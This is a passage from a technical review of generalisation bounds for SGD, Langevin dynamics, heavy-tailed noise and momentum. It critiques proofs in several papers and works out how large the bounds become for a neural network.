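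The squared loss is not Lipschitz, so they transfer this result to W_ρ, the weighted semimetric that Farghly and Rebeschini used for SGLD. Their bound for the discrete algorithm is

|expected generalisation error| ≤ C₃ · min{ηt, n(η + 2/α)/(n − k)} · [(1/n)(η/√k + √η + √k + k/√η) + η + η/√k].

The constant C₃ grows polynomially with the number of parameters d, whereas the SGLD constants under one-point dissipativity grow exponentially. For fixed k and small η, the dominant terms are 1/(n√η) and η. They balance when η is of order n^(−2/3), which makes the bound of order n^(−2/3) too. The SGLD bound has √η in place of η, so its rate is n^(−1/2). For n = 50,000, n^(−2/3) is 0.0007 and n^(−1/2) is 0.0045.

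The discretisation term is smaller because label noise moves the parameters by only order η per step, while SGLD noise moves them by order √η.

### Checking the assumptions

No loss satisfies the assumptions of this theorem. Uniform dissipativity requires

⟨g_I(θ) − g_I(θ′), θ − θ′⟩ ≥ (α/2)‖θ − θ′‖².

Another assumption is that the gradient on every example is M-Lipschitz with M < α/2. The same inner product is then at most M‖θ − θ′‖², which is strictly less than (α/2)‖θ − θ′‖². The condition M < α/2 appears in both Huh and Rebeschini's preprint and the version published at AISTATS 2024.

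The condition is also unnecessary. It arises in deriving the one-point form of dissipativity, where the proof bounds the gradient at the origin using an inequality that already assumes the one-point form. This circular calculation has a solution only if M < α/2. Strong convexity gives the one-point form directly for any M, with m = α/4 and b = g²/α, where g is the largest gradient norm at the origin.

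Two more steps in the proof need repair. To return from W₂ to W_ρ, the proof uses the bound that W₂ is at most a constant times W_ρ. This bound is false. If two laws differ only in that a share p of the mass has moved a small distance s, W₂ is s√p but W_ρ is of order sp. In the discretisation lemma, an error in factoring the expression changes a noise term from order η² to order η⁴. A Lipschitz condition on ∇ŷ would justify the smaller order, and uniform dissipativity at a fixed maximum learning rate implies such a condition.

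We can avoid all three problems by working with the discrete algorithm. Let two runs on the same data share their minibatches and label errors, and let Δ be the difference between them. Uniform dissipativity contains exactly the term needed to cancel the variance that label noise adds in one step, which leaves

E‖Δₜ₊₁‖² ≤ (1 − αη + η²M²) E‖Δₜ‖².

For η ≤ α/(2M²), the mean distance shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − αη/4 per step. Now contract first and change the data afterwards. Let D bound the mean difference between the gradients on any two examples along the run, and let ℓ be the Lipschitz constant of ŷ in θ. The changed example moves the law by at most η(D + 2δℓ)/n per step, so

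W₁(law of θₜ, law of θ′ₜ) ≤ 4(D + 2δℓ)/(αn)

at all times. For a Lipschitz evaluation loss, this gives a generalisation bound of order 1/n at a fixed learning rate and for every minibatch size. The rate n^(−2/3) is therefore a product of the original proof.

All that remains of the non-convex claim is that the model may be non-linear in its parameters. Without weight decay, uniform dissipativity rules out exact fits when the minibatch size k is smaller than the number of parameters d. This is because the second-derivative matrix of the minibatch loss at an exact fit is the average of ∇ŷ∇ŷᵀ, which has rank at most k. Uniform dissipativity therefore excludes the case where minibatch noise has vanished, which is where label noise would be most useful.

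The comparison with SGLD is also flawed. Huh and Rebeschini attribute the faster rate to label noise, but their contraction rate does not depend on δ, and contraction still holds without label noise. For strongly convex losses, projected SGD without added noise already had a bound of order 1/n in 2015. To put the two algorithms on equal terms, Huh and Rebeschini argue that one-point dissipativity can imply uniform dissipativity on a bounded parameter space. Their lemma requires the bound on ‖θ‖ to lie in an interval whose upper end is negative, so it never applies. A two-valley loss restricted to a bounded interval is a counterexample to the implication.

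### Why heavy tails were proposed

Gaussian noise almost never produces a very large step, but empirical studies of SGD have found large deviations to be much more frequent. These deviations depend on the learning rate, the minibatch size and the data, and researchers have modelled them with α-stable noise. The tail index α, which is unrelated to the dissipativity constant above, satisfies 0 < α ≤ 2. The noise is Gaussian when α = 2. When α < 2, the probability of a value larger than x falls only like x^(−α), so the variance is infinite, and the mean absolute value is finite only if α > 1. Stable laws are the limits that suitably scaled sums of independent, identically distributed variables can have, even when those variables have infinite variance.

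At a fixed θ, however, a minibatch gradient takes only finitely many values, so its variance is finite. The heavy tails come from multiplying θ repeatedly by random factors. In one-dimensional least squares with single-example steps, for example, each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηx² and adds ηxy. Suppose η = 0.5, with x² = 1 for three quarters of the examples and x² = 6 for the rest. The factor is then ½ with probability ¾ and −2 with probability ¼. Its mean square is 1.19, so the variance of θ grows without limit unless the model fits every example exactly. Its mean absolute value is 0.875, so the mean of |θ| stays finite. The long-run distribution of θ has finite moments only of order below log₂3, about 1.58.

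W₁ is the better distance here because two runs that share their training examples contract in W₁ by a factor of 0.875 per step, while their mean squared distance grows by 19% per step. The least-squares theorem of Zhu and colleagues covers this case directly and gives a time-independent bound of order 1/n without any model of the noise.

### Stability under α-stable noise

For general losses, Raj, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed SGD with General Loss Functions*, put the heavy tails into the noise itself. They study

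dθ = −∇F_S(θ) dt + dLₜ, with 1 < α < 2,

where L is an α-stable Lévy process. Like Brownian motion, it has independent increments, but its path jumps, and over a time s it moves by s^(1/α) times a standard α-stable vector. The noise has the same strength everywhere and does not depend on the data, so the equation is a stand-in for SGD and not an approximation derived from it.

They assume the two-point form of dissipativity, although the printed inequality has the wrong sign for a loss gradient. The loss must also have bounded second and third derivatives. Finally, replacing an example x by x̂ may change the gradient at θ by at most K₂‖x − x̂‖(2‖θ‖ + 1). Suppose W₁ between two copies on the same data is at most Ae^(−ct) times their initial distance, and the mean of ‖θₜ‖ is at most C₀(1 + ‖θ₀‖). If no two examples are more than D apart, their bound on the long-run laws for neighbouring datasets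 is

W₁ ≤ (Ae^c/c + 1) · e^M · K₂(2C₀ + 1) · D/n.

A similar bound holds at finite times. The proof replaces one dataset with the other, one time interval at a time, as in the perturbation argument for Markov chains.

No similar bound is possible in W_p for p > α. For the loss (θx)² in one dimension, the long-run law is α-stable with a scale that depends on the average of x². If changing an example changes that average, the W₁ distance between the old and new laws is the difference in scale times the mean absolute value of a unit-scale α-stable variable, which is finite, but the W_p distance is infinite however small the difference in scale.

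Raj and colleagues use their bound to explain why test performance may improve as the tails get heavier and then deteriorate. They assume that A and c don't depend on α, so α affects the bound only through C₀. For large d, their formula for C₀ falls as α drops from 2, then rises again near 1. They place the minimum at a value of α that works out to 0.92, outside the range α > 1 in which the theorem holds. For d = 10,000, the formula actually reaches its minimum at about α = 1.04.

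I don't think this explains the effect, because the formula for C₀ is far from the true mean norm. For the loss ½‖θ‖² the long-run law is known exactly. With d = 10,000 and a start at the origin:

| Tail index α | C₀ from the formula | Exact long-run mean of ‖θ‖ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (limit) | 4,000,000 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 280,000 | 163 |
| 1.2 | 54,000 | 382 |

As the tails get heavier, the estimate falls but the true mean rises. For the loss ½‖θ − z‖², the tail index does not affect the gap between the runs, because the noise they share cancels in their difference.

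Using the same constants A and c for every α may be valid, but the resulting bound also hides the clearest advantage of heavy tails, which is that α-stable noise can jump across a barrier that Gaussian noise has to climb. For α = 1.5 in one dimension, a jump of more than 10 to the right occurs about once every 160 units of time, however high the barrier. Gaussian noise with β = 1 takes time of order e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸, to cross a barrier of height 20.

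Raj and colleagues cite two earlier sets of neural-network experiments as evidence for a non-monotone effect, one by Barsbey and colleagues in 2021 and the other by an overlapping group in 2023. These experiments show that the pattern occurs, but not that C₀ causes it.

For the discrete algorithm, the bound gains an error term of order η^(2/α − 1) from comparing each run with its stochastic differential equation. At α = 1.5 this is η^(1/3), so reducing it to 1/n for n = 50,000 requires a learning rate of about 10⁻¹⁴. The exponent tends to zero as α approaches 2, even though the error for Gaussian noise is known to be of order η under suitable conditions. Dupuis and Şimşekli tightened the continuous-time theory in 2024 by studying how the density of the parameters evolves.

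### Momentum with heavy-tailed noise

Most practical versions of SGD use momentum, which keeps a running velocity v and moves the parameters along it. Dang, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, extend the previous result to

dθ = v dt, dv = −ωv dt − ∇F_S(θ) dt + ζ dLₜ,

where ω is the friction and ζ the strength of the noise. The noise acts only on the velocity and reaches the parameters through it. They assume a form of one-point dissipativity and take contraction in W₁ from a 2022 theorem of Bao and Wang. The stability bound is again of order 1/n for all times, with a discretisation error of order η^(1/α). Because some constants in the contraction theorem are not explicit, they compare the result with SGD only for quadratic losses.

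In that comparison, the two bounds have the same formula and differ in a single number. Without momentum, it is the smallest eigenvalue of the curvature matrix H, the average of xxᵀ. With momentum, it is the smallest singular value of the matrix

[ 0, −I ; H, ωI ],

which governs θ and v together. The singular value is never larger than the eigenvalue, and the formula decreases in this number, so the bound with momentum is never smaller. Dang and colleagues conclude that momentum can harm generalisation when the noise is heavy-tailed, and that lower friction is better.

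The conclusion does not follow, because singular values do not give the decay rate of a non-symmetric system. That rate is the smallest real part of the matrix's eigenvalues. In one dimension:

| Curvature | Friction ω | Rate used in the bound | True rate with momentum | Rate without momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

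With low friction and curvature 1, the system oscillates and contracts 19 times more slowly than assumed in the proof. With curvature 0.01, it contracts five times faster than SGD without momentum, and this speedup is the usual reason for using momentum.

The quadratic bounds also can't be right as printed. They are proportional to the size of the starting point, so they would be zero for runs that start at the origin, but the long-run laws for two datasets with different curvature differ wherever the runs start. In one dimension we can compute the true distance between the long-run laws of θ. For α = 1.5, curvature 2, friction 3 and the same ζ, a small change in curvature moves the law 31% less with momentum than without it.

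Dang and colleagues tested their prediction on synthetic quadratic problems with 1,000 examples, 100 or 250 parameters, a learning rate of 0.05 and friction of 2.5 or 5. The median gap between test and training loss over 250 random seeds was smaller for plain SGD than for SGD with momentum in every setting. They also trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, with three seeds each and nearly perfect training accuracy. Plain SGD again did better, and higher friction made the results with momentum worse.

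However, the runs differed in more than momentum. On the synthetic problems, Dang and colleagues multiplied the noise in the momentum runs by 1/η, or 20, to equalise its scale. Each random kick then moves the parameters as far at first as in SGD. But the velocity persists, so the kick eventually moves them 1/(ηω) times as far, which is 8 times for ω = 2.5 and 4 times for ω = 5. They did not scale up the gradients, so the momentum runs had 20 times as much noise relative to the gradients, and I think this could account for much of the difference. Lower friction also means more momentum, since a step retains 87.5% of the velocity at ω = 2.5 and 75% at ω = 5. So within the momentum runs, more momentum went with a smaller gap.

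### Momentum without a noise model

The 2026 paper by Lei and colleagues treats SGD with momentum directly, without dissipativity, added noise or a differential equation. In the version due to Polyak, a step is

m ← νm + ∇f(θ, z), θ ← θ − ηm, with 0 ≤ ν < 1.

They assume that the loss on every example is non-negative, convex and M-smooth. If η ≤ (1 − ν)²/(M(1 + ν)(3 − ν)), the mean squared distance after t steps between the models trained on S and on S⁽ⁱ⁾ is at most

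(2(1 + ν)²/(1 − ν)³ + t/((1 − ν)²n)) · (8eMη²/n) · Σ E F_S(θⱼ),

where the sum runs over the first t iterates. For ν = 0 this matches the known result for plain SGD. At a fixed η, momentum worsens the bound on the distance by a factor of order (1 − ν)^(−3/2), which is about 32 for ν = 0.9.

Comparing values of ν at a fixed η is not quite fair, because each gradient eventually moves the parameters by η/(1 − ν) times its length. If we hold this effective learning rate constant, the term with t/n does not depend on ν, and the other term grows only like 1/(1 − ν). Momentum then barely increases the bound in long runs, where t is much larger than n/(1 − ν).

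Time-independent bounds for SGD with momentum exist in the strongly convex case, but they hold only when the momentum is very small. Lei and colleagues discuss one by Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues that requires the momentum parameter ν to satisfy ν < ηMγ/(3(M + γ)) for a γ-strongly convex loss. With M = 1, γ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, ν has to be below 0.00033, while practical values are often around 0.9.

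The choice of stability measure also matters. Attia and Koren construct a smooth convex loss on which the uniform stability constant of Nesterov's accelerated method, run with full gradients, grows exponentially with the number of steps. Lei and colleagues prove polynomial growth for the stochastic version, but they average the distances over datasets, so the two results are compatible.

The new bound also depends on time. If the training loss levels off above zero, the bound on the distance grows like t/n. If the training losses add up to a finite total, as they can when the model fits every example, the bound grows only like √t/n. A perfect fit therefore improves this bound, even though it removes the minibatch noise that contraction would need.

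## Bounds that stay finite without contraction

Stability bounds compare two training runs. Another approach compares the law of a single run's trained parameters with a probability law fixed before anyone sees the data. If the two laws stay close, the parameters can't depend much on the training set, and the generalisation error is small. This approach does not need contraction, and since 2025 it has given bounds for Langevin training that hold at all times and have small constants.

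### Distance from a law fixed in advance

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two laws ρ and ν with densities,

KL(ρ‖ν) = E_ρ ln(ρ(θ)/ν(θ)).

The KL divergence of ρ from ν is zero when the two laws agree, and infinite when ρ gives positive probability to a set that has probability zero under ν. For two Gaussians with variance σ² in every direction and means a distance r apart, it equals r²/(2σ²). KL divergence therefore measures displacement relative to the noise, whereas the Wasserstein distance is r for every σ.

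PAC-Bayes theory turns a bound on this divergence into a bound on the generalisation error. Let the evaluation loss lie between 0 and 1, let ρ be the law of the trained parameters given the dataset, and write G(θ) for the population risk minus the empirical risk at θ. For any s > 0, a standard inequality gives

s·E_ρ G ≤ KL(ρ‖ν) + ln E_ν e^(sG).

Parameters drawn from ν are independent of the data, so under ν the quantity G averages n independent terms, and e^(sG) has mean at most e^(s²/(8n)). Markov's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over datasets,

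E_ρ G ≤ (KL(ρ‖ν) + ln(1/δ))/s + s/(8n).

*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) derives this form from a more general theorem. With the best s, the right-hand side is √((KL(ρ‖ν) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). Strictly, one has to choose s before seeing the data, but the best s depends on the divergence, which usually depends on the data. An inequality by Maurer avoids this problem but replaces ln(1/δ) with the larger ln(2√n/δ).

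### Langevin bounds from 2017 to 2023

Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, used the fact that a gradient step shared by two runs may push their parameters far apart but can't make their laws easier to tell apart. For the Langevin equation, they bound the expected generalisation error after a training time T by

DC√(βT)/(√2·n),

where D bounds the difference between the gradients on any two examples and C bounds the evaluation loss. Their proof drops a factor of √2 in one step but is loose by the same factor in another, so the constant is right. The bound needs no convexity and grows only like √T.

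Their other result adds weight decay and stays bounded. Start the parameters from ν = N(0, I/(βλ)), the law that weight decay and noise would maintain if there were no data. The gradient of the unpenalised training loss F_S drives the parameters' law pₜ away from ν, and weight decay and noise bring it back:

(d/dt) KL(pₜ‖ν) ≤ −(λ/2) KL(pₜ‖ν) + (β/2) E‖∇F_S(θₜ)‖².

For an L-Lipschitz loss, the divergence therefore never exceeds βL²/λ, and the generalisation error is of order L√(β/(λn)) at all times. A similar bound holds for SGLD itself. The difficulty is that L can be very large for a neural network.

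Li, Luo and Qiao (2019), in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, replaced L by the gradients that occur during training. For full-gradient steps with Gaussian noise, their bound is

(√2·C/n)·√(β Σ η E gₜ),

where gₜ is the mean squared norm of the single-example gradients at step t. In their experiments this sum was much larger for random labels than for true ones, so the bound can distinguish memorising from learning. It still grows with time, though slowly once the gradients are small. For a training loss bounded by C plus weight decay, they also proved a bound for the Langevin equation that levels off at

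2e^(4βC)·CL√(β/λ)/n.

This has the faster rate 1/n, but the exponential factor is 55 for βC = 1 and above 10¹⁷ for βC = 10.

Most information-theoretic bounds before 2023 grew with time because they measured the information about the dataset in the whole path of parameters, which increases with every step. Futami and Fujisawa's time-independent bound measures only the information in the last iterate, so later noise can erase what earlier steps contributed. However, their recursion for the divergence between models trained on two datasets contains a term that remains even if the datasets are identical. The term disappears for bounded losses with weight decay, but the factor e^(4βC) then returns.

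### Divergence from initialisation

Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, removed both the Lipschitz constant and the exponential. They study

dθ = −∇F_S(θ) dt − λθ dt + √(2/β) dB,

again started from ν = N(0, I/(βλ)), with F_S non-negative and twice continuously differentiable. The stationary law π_S has density e^(−βF_S)/Z relative to ν, where Z is a normalising constant. This is the Gibbs form. For any law p, splitting the logarithm of p/ν into those of p/π_S and π_S/ν gives

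KL(p‖ν) = KL(p‖π_S) − β E_p F_S − ln Z.

Now apply this identity to pₜ and to p₀ = ν, for which the left-hand side is zero. Subtracting removes Z:

KL(pₜ‖ν) = KL(pₜ‖π_S) − KL(p₀‖π_S) + β(E F_S(θ₀) − E F_S(θₜ)).

The first two terms on the right add up to at most zero. When the same random transition acts on two laws, their divergence can't increase, and π_S is unchanged by the transition. Harel and colleagues call this a generalised second law of thermodynamics, after work by Cover. Hence

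KL(pₜ‖ν) ≤ β(E F_S(θ₀) − E F_S(θₜ)) ≤ β E F_S(θ₀).

So the law moves away from its starting point by at most β times the fall in the mean training loss. The proof does not use the rate at which pₜ approaches π_S, so the same bound holds whether a run stays in one valley throughout training or explores them all.

Inserting this into the PAC-Bayes inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over datasets and at every time t,

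mean generalisation error ≤ √((β E F_S(θ₀) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The mean is over the randomness of training. The paper's general theorem has n in place of 2n, but its PAC-Bayes inequality supports the 2n. For example, if n = 10,000, β = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and the initial loss is ln 2 (the logistic loss of a classifier that gives both classes probability ½), the bound is √((693 + 3)/20,000), or about 0.1866. In the proof, s depends on the data, which is valid only if a limit on the initial loss is known in advance. Maurer's correction fixes this and raises the bound in the example to 0.1873.

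The bound for a single trained model, rather than an average, uses the largest initial loss instead of the mean. This largest loss is usually infinite when the initial weights are Gaussian and the training loss is unbounded. Harel and colleagues also treat weights that start uniformly distributed in a box and reflect at its walls. The largest loss is then finite but may depend on d. Neither version covers the worst parameters that a run visits during training. Leroux and colleagues review bounds that do, which involve the geometry of the whole trajectory.

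### The role of the matched initial law

Harel and colleagues construct a process whose first and last laws do not depend on the data, yet which overfits in between. Having initial and stationary laws that are each nearly independent of the data is therefore not enough to prevent overfitting. The Gibbs form rules this out by relating both laws to the same ν in both directions, so π_S must give some weight to every region where training can start.

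Matching the initial law p₀ to ν also removes the number of parameters from the bound. If the two differ, the term KL(p₀‖ν) is added to the numerator. Initialising every weight with twice the matched variance adds about 0.153 per parameter, or 153,000 for a million parameters, compared with 693 for the whole loss term in the example.

One therefore can't choose the initial variance, the noise and the weight decay separately. Suppose the weights start with variance 1/256, a standard scale for a layer of width 256. At β = 9,000 the matched weight decay is λ = 256/9,000 ≈ 0.028, more than 50 times the common value of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Harel and colleagues call the regularisation small, which is accurate when β is of the order of a large n but less accurate at the noise levels where their bound is strongest.

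Noise also raises the training loss. Near a minimum, each direction whose curvature is well above λ adds about 1/(2β) to the mean loss. In linear regression with d parameters, the noise adds d/(2β) in the long run, and Harel and colleagues conclude that it does little harm when d ≪ β ≪ n, which requires far more examples than parameters. In a larger network, the number of steeply curved directions, rather than d, has to be well below β.

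The trade-off is easier when the noise shrinks as the loss falls. Harel and colleagues derive the stationary distribution in a box for noise of variance 2(F_S + α)/β, with α > 0. The quantity βF_S in the proof then becomes (β + 1)·ln(1 + F_S/α). For α = 0.1 and a mean initial loss of ln 2, the initial mean of this quantity is at most 2.1(β + 1). It would be 6.9β if the noise variance were constant at 2α/β, its value at zero loss.

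### Experiments

Harel and colleagues used SGLD with a learning rate of 0.01 to train networks on two-class versions of three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (house numbers). They used fully connected networks with four hidden layers for the first two and a convolutional network for SVHN. Each cell gives the training error, the test error and the bound on their difference for δ = 0.01, in per cent.

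| β/n | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | – | – | 7.5 / 10.3 / 5.9 |
| 0.03 | 10.7 / 11.6 / 10.5 | 10.0 / 10.9 / 11.7 | 4.4 / 6.7 / 10.2 |
| 0.15 | 5.0 / 4.9 / 23.4 | 7.7 / 8.0 / 26.1 | 2.5 / 4.5 / 22.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 / 3.6 / 38.1 | 6.4 / 7.2 / 42.7 | 1.8 / 3.7 / 37.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 / 2.8 / 50.4 | 5.7 / 6.9 / 56.5 | 1.5 / 3.6 / 49.3 |
| 1 | 1.6 / 2.8 / 60.3 | 5.3 / 6.8 / 67.5 | 1.2 / 3.4 / 58.9 |
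| 2 | 0.9 / 2.6 / 85.3 | 4.3 / 6.7 / 95.4 | 0.9 / 3.7 / 83.3 |
| No added noise | 0.0 / 2.3 / above 100 | 2.5 / 6.8 / above 100 | – |

The training error plus the bound is a guarantee on the test error. It is below 50%, and so better than guessing, on all three datasets for β up to 0.4n. On MNIST the best guarantee is 21%, at a noise level where the test error is 11.6%, compared with 2.3% for training without added noise. The best guarantee therefore comes at the noise level where the model is least accurate, although on SVHN the test error hardly changes between β = 0.4n and 2n.

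Part of the looseness comes from the simple PAC-Bayes inequality. Harel and colleagues also state a version based on Maurer's inequality, which is tighter when the training error is small. With the same divergence bound and the measured training errors, this version bounds the test error on SVHN at 9.9% for β = 0.03n, where the measured test error is 6.7%. For MNIST at that noise level, the bound is 18%.

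These guarantees do not strictly apply to the networks in the table. The theorem requires continuous time and a twice differentiable loss, but the networks used ReLU activations and were trained in discrete steps.

The bound depends only on quantities known at the start of training, so it is the same for random labels, on which any model has a test error of 50%. It implies that Langevin training on random labels, at β = 0.15n and with the MNIST initial loss, would leave a mean training error of at least about 27%, so this much noise is enough to prevent the model from fully memorising the labels.

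In another experiment, each input was a string of 70 bits and its label was the parity of three of those bits. Networks trained with β between 1.5n and 12n generalised better than those with β ≥ n², which overfitted. Harel and colleagues report informative bounds in several of these runs. But with an initial loss of ln 2, the bound is already 0.72 at β = 1.5n, so it does not explain the improvement at the noise levels they highlight.

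### How the two routes differ

| | Contraction | Divergence from initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in n at fixed β | 1/n | 1/√n, or nearly 1/n when the training error is close to zero |
| Dependence on β | can be exponential for non-convex losses | √β |
| Dependence on d | through L and M, or exponential under one-point dissipativity | only through the initial loss |
| Mixing | needs a rate | not needed |
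| Smoothness | Lipschitz gradient, with M in the constants | two continuous derivatives, with no constant in the bound |
| Discrete steps | covered for SGLD | needs the discrete algorithm's stationary law |
| Noise | in every direction if the loss is non-convex, none if it is strongly convex | added noise with a known stationary law |
| Evaluation loss | Lipschitz, or the training loss itself under dissipativity | bounded, including the 0-1 loss |

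The contraction theorems' smoothness assumptions exclude the loss (uv − y)²/2 for a product of two weights, u and v, but the divergence bound requires only the mean initial loss. That mean is (y² + 1/(βλ)²)/2, which equals 1 when y = 1 and βλ = 1.

When the divergence and contraction bounds both apply, either can be tighter. The earlier toy problem had L = M = β = 1 and n = 50,000. If the initial loss is 1 and the evaluation loss is 1-Lipschitz and bounded by 1, the divergence bound at δ = 0.05 is 0.0063 for every λ. The sharpest contraction bound was 0.0003 at λ = 1, 0.010 at λ = 0.5 and about 570 at λ = 0.1. The contraction bound is tighter when weight decay makes the problem nearly convex, but it quickly becomes useless as weight decay weakens.

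Under contraction, the laws for neighbouring datasets lie within order 1/n of each other. Harel and colleagues show only that each law lies within a fixed divergence of ν, so two laws can satisfy their bound and still be far apart.

The Wasserstein distance remains useful when an algorithm has no noise. Gradient descent on a strongly convex loss converges to a single point. The KL divergence of its law from any continuous law then tends to infinity, while the W₁ distance between runs on neighbouring datasets remains of order 1/n.

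The argument about divergences still holds for discrete steps, but the stationary law is usually unknown, except for a quadratic loss. Suppose F_S is aθ²/2, the algorithm uses full gradients, and the initial law is the stationary law of the discrete algorithm run without data. The proof then has βF_S multiplied by 1 − η(a + 2λ)/2 where it previously had βF_S, so discrete steps make this bound slightly smaller when η is below 2/(a + 2λ). No comparable formula is known for a neural network.

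### Entropy flow for other algorithms

In *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations*, Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) object that the stationary law in Harel and colleagues' theorem may not exist and its density may be impossible to compute. They replace it with the stationary law ν of a reference algorithm that ignores the data. For SGLD with weight decay, the natural reference is the same algorithm with the loss gradient removed. Its stationary law is Gaussian.

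To differentiate the divergence with respect to time, they let the algorithm take its steps at random moments, on average one per unit of time. This is called Poissonisation, because the number of steps by time t has a Poisson distribution with mean t. After 10,000 units of time, for example, the algorithm has taken 10,000 steps, give or take about 100. The law ρₜ of the parameters satisfies

(d/dt) KL(ρₜ‖ν) = Aₜ − Bₜ.

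Aₜ compares one step of the algorithm with one step of the reference. Bₜ is never negative and describes how strongly the reference returns to ν. If Bₜ is at least γ KL(ρₜ‖ν), the mean generalisation error at time T for a loss between 0 and 1 is at most

√((∫₀ᵀ e^(−γ(T−t))Aₜ dt + e^(−γT) KL(ρ₀‖ν) + ln(3/δ))/n).

The influence of early steps therefore fades, as in the 2017 bound with weight decay. For the SGLD reference, γ = ηλ. Aₜ depends mainly on the divergence between one step with the gradient and one without it, which is at most (ηβ/4)·E‖g_I‖². The bound has no error from approximating the steps by a differential equation, but it again depends on the size of the gradients.

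The method also covers algorithms without added noise, including plain SGD. In that case, Aₜ depends on the W₂ distance between one step of SGD and one step of the reference. The estimate assumes that the gradient of ln(ρₜ/ν) grows at most linearly in θ. If SGD converges to a point, as it does on a strongly convex loss when the model fits every example exactly, ρₜ keeps narrowing and the constants in this assumption tend to infinity.

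To get from random step times back to the actual algorithm, Dupuis and colleagues assume that the algorithm's law after k steps is within Caᵏ of a limit in total variation, with a < 1. For a loss of size at most B, the generalisation errors of the two versions then differ by at most 2BC·e^(−(1−a)k). This assumption requires convergence, which Harel and colleagues did not need. If the loss has deep valleys, 1 − a can be exponentially small in β, so the conversion error may take very many steps to become small.

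## How large the bounds are for a neural network

Consider an ordinary training run: a network with d = 10⁷ parameters, n = 50,000 examples, minibatches of 128, weight decay λ = 10⁻⁴ and 300 passes through the data, or about 117,000 steps. Suppose also that L = M = 1, which is generous for a network of this size. In the time-independent bound of Farghly and Rebeschini, the contraction constant is then

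c₁ = exp(2βL²(M − λ)/λ²) ≈ exp(2 × 10⁸ · β).

For β = 1 this number has about 87 million digits.

### The bound over a real training run

For the continuous-time algorithm, the bound is C₂ · min{ηt, (C₁ + 1)n/(n − k)} · k/n. The first term in the minimum, ηt, is the elapsed time, and the second is constant in time. The second term can be the smaller one only when ηt exceeds C₁, which is at least 8/λ = 80,000 at every noise level. At a learning rate of 0.1, the whole run lasts only 11,700 units of time, so the bound keeps growing throughout the run.

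Since tk/n is the number of passes through the data, the growing half equals 4L²c₁ times the learning rate times the number of passes. Even with c₁ = 1, it would exceed 1 after two and a half passes and reach 120 by the end of the run.

For the discrete algorithm, Farghly and Rebeschini suggest a learning rate η of order 1/(n²d), which is 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ here. The table compares the two learning rates over the same 117,000 steps. The fourth row gives the cap that weight decay alone guarantees, (2L²/λ)(1 − e^(−ληt)).

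| Quantity at the end of the run | η = 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time ηt | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 11,700 |
| Distance that added noise moves the parameters, β = 1 | 0.01 | 300,000 |
| Discretisation term √(ηd) | 0.00002 | 1,000 |
| Cap on ε for any two datasets | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 14,000 |
| Growing half of the bound, before multiplying by c₁ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 120 |

At the smaller rate, two runs give nearly identical models whether their datasets are neighbouring or unrelated, because training has hardly begun. The loss gradients have moved the parameters by at most 5 × 10⁻¹², and the noise has moved them two billion times as far. At a thousand steps per second, reaching one unit of elapsed time would take about 800,000 years.

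A better proof could reduce the exponent only to βL²(M − λ)/(2λM), the smallest value that L, M and λ allow, which is about 5,000β here. An exponent of 1 would then require β = 0.0002, and at that β the noise would give each parameter a long-run standard deviation of about 7,000.

For comparison, Leroux and colleagues review a classical bound based on the number of small balls needed to cover the parameter space, which does not depend on the training algorithm. For a loss between 0 and 1 and the same n, d and L, this bound is about 66, which is also vacuous but far smaller than the contraction bound at β = 1.

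### Slow mixing and permuted hidden units

Part of this size comes from the problem itself, because crossing a barrier of height h takes a time of order e^(βh). One of Harel and colleagues' networks still had a test error of only 6.7% at β = 1,500, which is 0.03n. At that noise level, the noise can be expected to cross barriers up to a height of only about 0.006 in 11,700 units of time. A barrier of height 0.05 would take about 10³² units.

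But some of the barriers have no bearing on generalisation. Take a network with two hidden units and one input, ŷ(x) = tanh(ux) + tanh(vx), and let the labels come from the same network with u = 1 and v = 3. Given enough different inputs, the squared loss has one minimum at (1, 3) and another at (3, 1), about 2.8 apart. Two runs that start near different minima have laws about 2.8 apart until noise carries them across the line u = v. If the second run is the first with u and v swapped, the two networks make the same prediction on every input at every moment. A layer of 512 hidden units has 512! orderings, more than 10¹¹⁶⁶, and each gives a copy of the same minimum.

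Training does not have to mix these copies. The usual initialisation draws the weights of all the hidden units in a layer independently from the same distribution, so every ordering of the units is equally likely at the start. The orderings stay equally likely during training because SGD and SGLD treat the units alike. *Uniform-in-time concentration in two-layer neural networks via transportation inequalities* (Guillin, Nectoux and Stos, 2026) proves this property, called exchangeability, for two-layer networks.

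W₁ between two exchangeable laws is the same whether or not one first matches the hidden units optimally. To see this, take any coupling of the two networks, match their units, and then apply the same random reordering to both. The reordering restores the two laws and leaves the matched distance unchanged. A stability proof therefore needs contraction only between exchangeable laws, and barriers between permuted copies do not slow this contraction. This does not improve the constant c₁, because c₁ covers every pair of starting laws, including those concentrated on a single copy.

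Symmetry does not remove barriers between solutions that make different predictions, such as the two minima in the earlier example with one flipped label.

### Contraction in other distances

*Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction* (Kozachkov, Wensing and Slotine, 2022) uses more of the problem's structure by measuring distance with a metric that can vary from point to point. If two runs of an optimiser on the same data approach each other at rate c in such a metric, the stability constant tends to at most 2χL²/(cn), where χ measures how much the metric distorts ordinary distance. This result covers some non-convex losses, including the paper's example, the Rosenbrock function, whose only minimum lies in a long curved valley.

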